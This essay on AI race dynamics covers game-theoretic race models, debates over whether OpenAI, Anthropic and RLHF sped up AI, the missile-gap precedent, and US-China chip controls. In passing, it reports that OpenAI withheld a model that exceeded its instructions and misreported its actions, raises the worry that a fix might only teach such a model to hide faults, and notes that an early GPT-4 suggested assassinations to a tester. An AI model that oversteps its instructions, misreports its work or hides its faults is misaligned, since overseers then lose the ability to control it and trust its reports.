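Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

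In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could lower the risk if they led to more safety research. To see how much this might help, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, far beyond anything in the accord. The labs respond by raising capability research to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1%.

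The claim about speed follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, each lab picks one share of compute for capability research and keeps it to the end, so no lab can pause when it finds a fault. OpenAI did pause in September when it found one, and an outside auditor might occasionally persuade a company to pause. Gan does not model how well audits work.

A company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopted the speed that would be best for all of them, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring.

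### When a race cancels the whole gain

Gan's labs give back about a third of a safety gain at most, but competitors in older race models can give back all of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system then works safely with probability *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one settles on

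*s* = μ / (*en*)

or on complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 0.8, *s* is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider better safety technology, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose a new technique raises the winner's chance of avoiding disaster by 20 percentage points without slowing development. Each team can then cut its precautions from 0.4 to 0.2 and be as safe as before. Teams will do so because the technique does not change how much risk they will accept for a better chance of winning. The race therefore cancels the entire safety gain, leaving the chance of disaster at 60%.

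If the technique added 50 points, the teams would drop all their precautions and the chance of disaster would be 50%. With nothing left to cut, any further improvement would lower the risk by its full amount. A technique that halved how much each precaution slows a team would do much better. It would have the same effect as doubling μ, so *s* would rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

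In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a safety improvement can even backfire. Two states compete to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each can use the most powerful version it is able to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, with low enmity and one state ahead, what they do depends on the chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version:

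| Chance of disaster per use | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the state behind catches up |
| About 17% to 20% | The state behind waits, and both use the most powerful version if it catches up |
| Below about 17% | Both use the most powerful version from the start |

An improvement from 40% to 25% changes nothing, because neither state uses the dangerous version at either level. An improvement from 21% to 16% raises the overall risk, because both states start using a version they had avoided. Below 16%, every further improvement helps. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* accordingly limits the warning to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Bitter enemies may already be using them, in which case safer versions reduce the danger.

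The paper is a preliminary draft, and its thresholds depend on chosen numbers and on the assumption that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them. Its results differ from Gan's largely because Gan's labs start out racing and adjust their speed gradually, whereas Stafford and colleagues' states can switch from caution to recklessness after a small improvement.

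Both models fit a broader finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In Gan's model, doubling the advantage of a head start raises the risk from 75% to 81%, while halving it lowers the risk to 49%.

Before paying for a safety improvement, a funder can therefore ask what developers are holding back, and whether the improvement would lead them to release it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions. Fixing both faults would probably bring a similar model to market sooner. That would be good if the model had no other serious faults, but bad if the fix had only taught it to hide these two.

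## Did safety-motivated companies and methods speed up AI?

People who feared what other developers would do with AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and people with similar fears helped DeepMind get started. Critics argue that all three companies brought the danger closer. They point to capability externalities, which are advances in what AI systems can do that result from work meant to make them safe.

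### Three companies

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who provided its first major funding. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds safety research, later bought a stake of about 1%. Google acquired the company in 2014.

A year later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, founded OpenAI with several others. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a counterpoint to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also said that during an argument, Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk described the opposite of Google as an open-source nonprofit, in testimony quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned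 ‘charity’ mission*.

Musk gave this account while suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's 2015 charter supports part of it. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that the charter promised "open source technology for the public benefit" and ruled out private gain.

The plan assumed that a second leading laboratory would be safer than Google alone because it would be open and have no shareholders. But OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft and later kept its best models closed. OpenAI and Microsoft say that Musk supported a for-profit arm. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

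Anthropic came out of a disagreement inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety there, also co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. This plan could work only if people who shared his caution controlled the release, but they didn't. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

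Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 the company said that it needed capable models for safety research but did not want to speed up capabilities. It had trained its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for research before offering it to the public. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than any then available.

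Amodei argues that Anthropic should compete because a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures. But staying at the front requires customers and investors, who give Anthropic the same reasons to hurry as everyone else. The race models in the last section suggest that one careful company can reduce the risk somewhat if it goes slower than its rivals. They give less support to a company that keeps pace with its rivals, unless its safety work is much better or the rivals do copy it.

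Elon Musk said in July 2026 that he had helped to cause what he feared: "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He said he had not intended this. He recalled that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic, which he called the current leader in AI, had then split off from it. He concluded that every course of action leads to acceleration, so one can either be sad about it or join in.

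The remark is good evidence that founding OpenAI had an effect Musk did not want, but he did not estimate how large that effect was. His conclusion also does not follow from the remark. He had tried one approach, founding a competing laboratory, and its failure to slow AI is weak evidence about approaches that don't involve one, such as funding only safety research. Musk now has his own AI company, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that his decision to look on the bright side of AI suits his interests.

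### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could also spend on making its systems more capable. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

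*OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected much more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if that happened. It wanted a part in OpenAI's decisions, better relationships with top researchers and more respect for safety as a subject. It also noted a disagreement with OpenAI, which had emphasised distributing AI widely at its launch. Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove safer, and by 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view.

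The page disclosed that Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic. These ties meant that the people best placed to question the decision were close to those who would benefit from it, though they do not show that the decision was wrong.

Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger, objected within weeks. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else for the board seat, which he took to be social backing as an organisation that cared about safety.

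A defender who had looked through the correspondence from the time and spoken to Karnofsky gave a different account in a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. The defender said that young organisations often give major backers a board seat, and that Altman had welcomed Open Philanthropy to join but had not pressed it to. On the board, Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though the defender admitted that it is hard to show what any director changed. The defender also argued that, because OpenAI already existed, without the grant it would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner or received more from its first donors.

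Another participant replied that luck matters in research. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, a $30 million grant gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a laboratory that can already afford 100 draws, the grant adds about 9.5 percentage points, and for one that can afford 1,000 it adds almost nothing.

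The defender rejected the analogy because investors also respond to a good story and to smaller milestones. He added that OpenAI's first funders had promised up to $1 billion. But Musk, the main early donor, gave only $38 million in total, according to *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026). Open Philanthropy's grant was about four-fifths as large. That grant was too big a part of the nonprofit's early income to dismiss, though it did not create OpenAI.

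Open Philanthropy had planned to decide whether to renew the grant by asking whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. By 2021 several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, including Amodei and Christiano, had left. The board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, but Karnofsky was no longer a member. The known results therefore give little support to the main reason for the grant, although a director's influence may leave little evidence. To show that the grant backfired, critics would also need evidence that the money or the endorsement made OpenAI noticeably faster, and neither side has provided it.

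### Training on human ratings

The other disputed case is a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Amodei and colleagues described an early version in June 2017. They wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down, such as a good backflip.

A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r* that predicts these choices:

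P(person prefers A to B) = *e*^(*r*A) / (*e*^(*r*A) + *e*^(*r*B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. The robot then practises by trial and error to earn high scores, so a person does not have to watch every attempt. People in the experiments rated less than 1% of what the system did.

Christiano saw this as a first step. He expected that people would eventually be unable to judge what advanced systems were doing, and he wanted to work on that problem. In 2017, though, most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical because human ratings were too expensive.

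An attempt to apply the method to language in mid-2017 did not look promising, but a larger team led by Geoffrey Irving completed its first project with language models in 2019, with raters comparing pieces of text instead of clips. Christiano later took over the team and brought the method close to commercial use before he left in early 2021, and others at OpenAI applied it to products. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with this method. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

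Safety research contributed to the models as well as to the ratings. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. GPT-1 was too limited, so safety researchers helped to train larger models. They also studied how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size, and in January 2020 they published the resulting "scaling laws", which competitors could read. If safety research at OpenAI had the side effect of greatly advancing AI capabilities, this work on scale is probably a better explanation than RLHF.

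### Christiano's estimate and the replies

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent, which brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

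His main reason was that companies had good substitutes. They could train a chatbot to imitate well-written answers, which he thought worked nearly as well. Someone was sure to try human ratings anyway as models improved. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

He weighed several benefits against this small downside. Researchers can hardly study how human ratings fail until someone has a system that learns from them. Proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He also thought that keeping AI inconvenient to delay it was a bad strategy, and compared it to opposing a simpler tax system in the hope that painful taxes will turn voters against new ones.

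One commenter thought the extent to which human feedback training sped up AI had been greatly underestimated. The commenter argued that this training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The commenter added that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own version of the method except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

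Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, people would soon have noticed anyway.

The disagreement then shrank. The commenter estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that figure and thought an increase of this size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The commenter believed money drawn in by ChatGPT sped up progress three to five times as much as average AI spending, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than this.

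They still disagreed about how good the substitutes were. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated examples and a later one trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, though the two may have differed in other ways. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, known as Sydney, which had apparently been trained without RLHF and became notorious for hostile replies. The commenter considered it commercially unusable. This is only weak evidence that the substitute was much worse than Christiano thought, because the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess and Microsoft had released the chatbot in a hurry.

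Another reader argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This answers the objection but also limits his defence, because he cannot discount the harm on the grounds that others would have caused it and still count the benefit in full. If the method would have arrived two years later without him, both the safety research and the products that use it came two years early.

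The dispute over RLHF is partly about how much it sped up AI, and the two sides ended up closer than their opening claims suggest. An acceleration of a few weeks would be a small drawback if RLHF helps people supervise more capable systems, but even a few days would be too much if it only makes chatbots look well behaved. Christiano conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if the whole approach cannot work.

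### Four ways alignment work can backfire

The RLHF dispute is mostly about speed. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, look at a wider set of harms. They advise governments and foundations that support alignment work. They list four problems, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each:

| Problem | How the harm comes about | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
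| Relative progress | The work advances capabilities more than safeguards | Choose projects for their effect on large-scale risks; ask outside experts to look for harmful effects; share some findings only with groups that work to reduce risk |
| False sense of security | People think AI is safer than it is and drop other precautions | Use outside auditors; state whether a method will still work on more capable systems; keep the ability to withdraw a system |
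| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else | Let regulators block releases; protect models from theft by reckless developers |
| Bad principal | The system obeys someone who wants to do harm | Keep malicious people away from large computing clusters; limit open release of the most powerful models; punish misuse |

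A made-up example illustrates the dangerous valley. Suppose releasing a system earns its developer $10 billion and benefits nobody else. A disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $1 trillion. On average, the developer gains from a release if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. An alignment technique that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% leads the developer to release the system, and society is $90 billion worse off on average than without the release. A technique that cut the chance to 0.5% would leave society $5 billion better off.

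An early version of GPT-4 illustrates the bad principal problem. OpenAI had trained this version to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests, and never planned to release it. When a tester posed as someone who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. It was following its user's wishes very well.

Most of the accusations against OpenAI and its backers fall under relative progress. Guest and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Alignment work can make existing systems more useful, as critics say of RLHF. Researchers may discover something that also improves capabilities, as with the scaling laws. A developer can spend money meant for alignment on capabilities, which is a risk with any general grant. Alignment work can also make more people want to build powerful AI.

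A foundation can apply some of the remedies itself, such as asking outside experts to argue against a project before funding it. But the remedies for the dangerous valley and the bad principal mostly require governments to license releases or control access to chips. Where no government does this, a foundation has to judge each project under the rules that exist. Secrecy also has limits, and Christiano thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of using RLHF. Guest and colleagues still expect public support for alignment to do much more good than harm if these precautions are taken.

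### Would others have built the same systems?

The estimates of acceleration differ so much partly because they concern different actions:

| Action | Who made the estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | Powerful AI a few days sooner |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | Human-level AI one to four weeks sooner |
| Founding of OpenAI | A critic of Anthropic | A product like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner |

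The last figure is a guess, but Hao's history offers some evidence for it. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. After GPT-3, the head of Google's research division urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who wanted to build large language models. Chinese companies began funding such models on a large scale only after ChatGPT.

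Defenders can reply that the main ideas did not depend on anyone's concern about safety. The transformer came from researchers working on language processing, and Alec Radford, who first trained one at OpenAI to predict text, was not doing alignment research either. This is a good argument that the technology would have come eventually, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's founders, because Radford worked for the company they created and an idea can go undeveloped for years without funding.

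Delaying chatbots by several years would not necessarily have delayed dangerous AI by as much. Chips would have kept improving, so a company that started late could have scaled up faster. Christiano thinks this hardware overhang would have cancelled most of the benefit of going slower. Critics answer that early scaling increased demand for chips, so Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, built more of them. They argue that without this demand, a late starter would have had less hardware to use.

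The companies also gave safety researchers capable models to study and gave the public a reason to pay attention. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll, 70% of Americans agreed with it. ChatGPT probably helped draw this attention, but a similar chatbot from Google would presumably have done the same later.

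Whether founding OpenAI did harm depends on which years are most useful for preparation. Suppose, with invented dates, that without OpenAI the first impressive chatbot would have appeared in 2025 and dangerous systems in 2032. With OpenAI, the chatbot appears in 2022 and dangerous systems in 2030. People lose two years overall, but they have eight years of warning after the chatbot appears instead of seven. If ChatGPT drew in enough money to bring the dangerous systems forward to 2028, people lose four years overall and have only six years of warning.

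Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones, so he would gladly give up early years to gain later ones. Someone who thinks the solution needs decades of theory or treaty negotiation would see every lost year as harmful. In the 2028 case, the founding of OpenAI looks bad on either view. McLean's interviewees often named support for the leading AI companies as one of the field's mistakes, because it had led to a race, but we can't tell from their opinions which of these timelines is closer to the truth.

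## Policies built on the belief in a race

Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared what Google would do with powerful AI. Governments can reason about each other in the same way, and they have armies and national budgets to act with.

Suppose officials in one country believe that a rival is racing to build a powerful technology. They fund a crash programme and announce that they intend to win. The rival's officials had other priorities, but they now see a hostile state rushing ahead and start their own programme. When the first country's spies discover it, its officials conclude that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because each side becomes less safe by trying to protect itself.

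A simple game with invented payoffs shows when a mistaken belief can start such a race. Each country gets 10 if neither races, 4 if both do, 7 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If *p* is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth 7 − 3*p* on average and holding back is worth 10 − 10*p*, so racing is better only when *p* is above 3/7, about 43%. If the evidence supports 20% but officials believe 60%, they will race. The rival sees this and races too, and both countries get 4 instead of 10.

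The mistake matters only because both countries would rather hold back together than race alone. If racing alone were worth more than holding back together, say 12, each would race no matter what it believed about the other.

Critics of American nuclear programmes have long based their arguments on a version of this loop. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) summarises their case as the claim that other nuclear powers would show restraint if the United States did.

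### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives both the forecasts and the number that the Soviet Union actually deployed:

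| Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 by 1960 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| Actual deployment | 2 by the end of 1960 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the actual number of Soviet ICBMs at four, far below the forecast of 500. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer in place than the Soviets during the supposed missile gap.

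In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA, former agency analysts Bird and Bird attribute the error to effective Soviet secrecy, thin American intelligence, bias in some of the analysis, and deceptive announcements by Soviet leaders. But the successful missile tests were real, and Bird and Bird consider the estimates reasonable although wrong.

In the Arms Control Association's more critical account, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy, and people compared that number with how many the United States *planned* to deploy. The Defense Department did not begin to estimate what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960.

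Some people also benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile programme, gave higher estimates than the other services. John F. Kennedy relied on them in his 1960 presidential campaign, although Day rejects the story that Kennedy was told the truth only after he took office. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. His bluff may have deterred the United States, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

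Better photographs eventually corrected the error. American U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding many missiles. President Eisenhower kept the flights secret, so he could not use the pictures to answer his critics. Corona satellites then photographed much more of the country. In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy became president, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States.

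By then the government had started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. Bird and Bird attribute this to the Soviet successes of 1957, so the government might have funded some of the programmes even with an accurate count. But officials could not plan weapons purchases sensibly until the estimates improved. In 1967 President Johnson said of the years before satellite photography, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

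The belief in a missile gap was wrong, but it is less clear that the American build-up caused a Soviet one. A former special assistant to Eisenhower argued in The New York Review of Books that exaggerated threats had led the United States into a spiralling arms race. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disagreed. He pointed out that after the missile gap the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since 1956–61. This is good evidence against a spiral in which both sides keep spending more. It does not rule out a delayed Soviet response to the American build-up, which would also explain why the Soviets deployed more missiles than Americans expected in the 1960s.

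### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable given what the scientists knew. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, resigned in 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, although Japan had not been the reason for the race. Albert Einstein, who had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

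Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, draws on this history in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He warns people who work on AI not to "race your own shadow", by which he means racing without checking how close the competitor is. He suspects that the Allies could have learned sooner that Germany was far from a bomb.

### Is China racing?

In 2024 several Americans called for a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, urged the United States in his essay *Situational Awareness* to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy to beat China. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the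 Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

As with the missile gap, some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, soon after his essay came out Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. A financial motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence, though it does not make a claim false.

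Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the evidence for a US-China race for global dominance is weak. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of such a race began as a fiction and largely remains one. In The Wire China that September, he and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. They found that the government mainly wanted companies to use AI to strengthen the economy, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

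Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but it commits only to "explore development paths". The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led crash programme would require. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

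China does compete in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in the technology by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling senior officials in April 2025 that AI is a "strategic technology" and that China must master high-end chips. The Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit two Chinese companies with models that matched the best Western ones in 2024. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are rushing to build world-class models and that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. But it argues that they compete more on other things, and their budgets are far smaller. America's four largest cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone.

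Separating the two meanings of "race" resolves much of the disagreement. China clearly wants excellent models and widespread use of them. The commission's proposal needed the stronger claim that China's government is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first, and little public evidence supports that claim. The lack of evidence does not refute it, because secrecy could hide a programme, just as Soviet secrecy hid the lack of missiles. Saunders wants anyone who proposes to race China to track data-centre construction, which satellites can photograph. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

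Someone can accept all this and still want to race because they think the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world permanently. In the game above, racing alone would then have a payoff of 12. Rendall and colleagues answer that the winner might lose control of its own system. If there were an even chance of that, and losing control were worth 0, the expected payoff would fall from 12 to 6. Holding back together would again be the best outcome for both countries, so a mistaken belief about the rival could again do great harm.

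There are early signs that policies built on the belief in a race do harm. An American researcher was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, and the two governments have since announced a dialogue on AI, so a self-reinforcing race is not inevitable.

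### Export controls on chips

The belief in a race has shaped one major policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy had funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's views. The policy therefore came partly from the AI safety field, or at least from people close to it.

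The government's stated aim was to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems. According to Transformer, another motive was the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate for good. Limiting China's computing power was a way to slow China down. Dario Amodei has called for tighter controls and described a strategy in which a group of democracies builds powerful AI quickly while denying chips to its rivals. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but worries that combining maximum acceleration with maximum denial could lead to something worse than the threat itself.

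Critics of US chip export controls usually argue that they backfired by pushing China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. MIT Technology Review's *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) claims that the controls accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Nvidia also calls the controls misguided, though it has a commercial interest in selling those chips.

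China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the controls. The controls may have given this effort more urgency and more customers, but they did not start it. The efficiency of Chinese models can also support either side. Companies with plenty of chips have less reason to economise, so the efficiency suggests that the controls did limit computing power. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that a strategy based on sheer computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Export controls do not explain the shortage of money.

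Supporters and critics of chip controls could both be right, but about different years. In an invented example, China without controls imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10, with domestic output growing by 20% a year. With controls, it imports only 30, but domestic output grows by 60% a year. After three years, China gets 71 units a year with controls and 117 without. After five, it gets 135 with controls and 125 without. If AI becomes decisive within three years, the controls have worked, but if it takes ten, they may have strengthened China instead of weakening it. A government's judgement of chip controls therefore depends partly on when it expects AGI.

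Trump's advisers disagree about that, and his policy has been less consistent than Biden's. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no income from Chinese data centres in its revenue forecast. The reason could be American licensing, Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips, or both.

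To settle the matter, researchers would need to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls and compare it with what they actually have, including chips they make at home, smuggle in or rent abroad. Researchers could test whether the controls sped up domestic production by comparing chips with another technology that China wanted to make for itself but that foreign governments did not restrict. To test the efficiency claim, they could compare Chinese and American developers over the same years. If American companies with plentiful chips became more efficient just as fast, scarcity was probably not the main cause of the Chinese gains.

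Even this comparison of chip counts would leave out the danger of war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The ruling was one person's judgement in a game with 12 players.

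### An experiment with a visible rival

The loop also requires people to take more risks when they see a rival doing so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested for this in an online game between pairs of participants playing competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

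The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the table below, Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

| Comparison | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 60% or 90% | Planned in advance | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.03) |
| Maximum risk of 10%, or one of the higher levels | Added later | *d* = 0.34 (against 60%) and 0.32 (against 90%) |
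| Rival's last choice was Unsafe, not Safe | Exploratory | Odds of choosing Unsafe 1.8 to 2.4 times as high |
| One step further behind, when both had just chosen Safe | Exploratory | Odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.3 times as high |

The researchers had also predicted that people's taste for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no such link. After their planned tests failed, they searched the data for other patterns. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their central findings come from this exploratory work and are associations that do not establish cause and effect.

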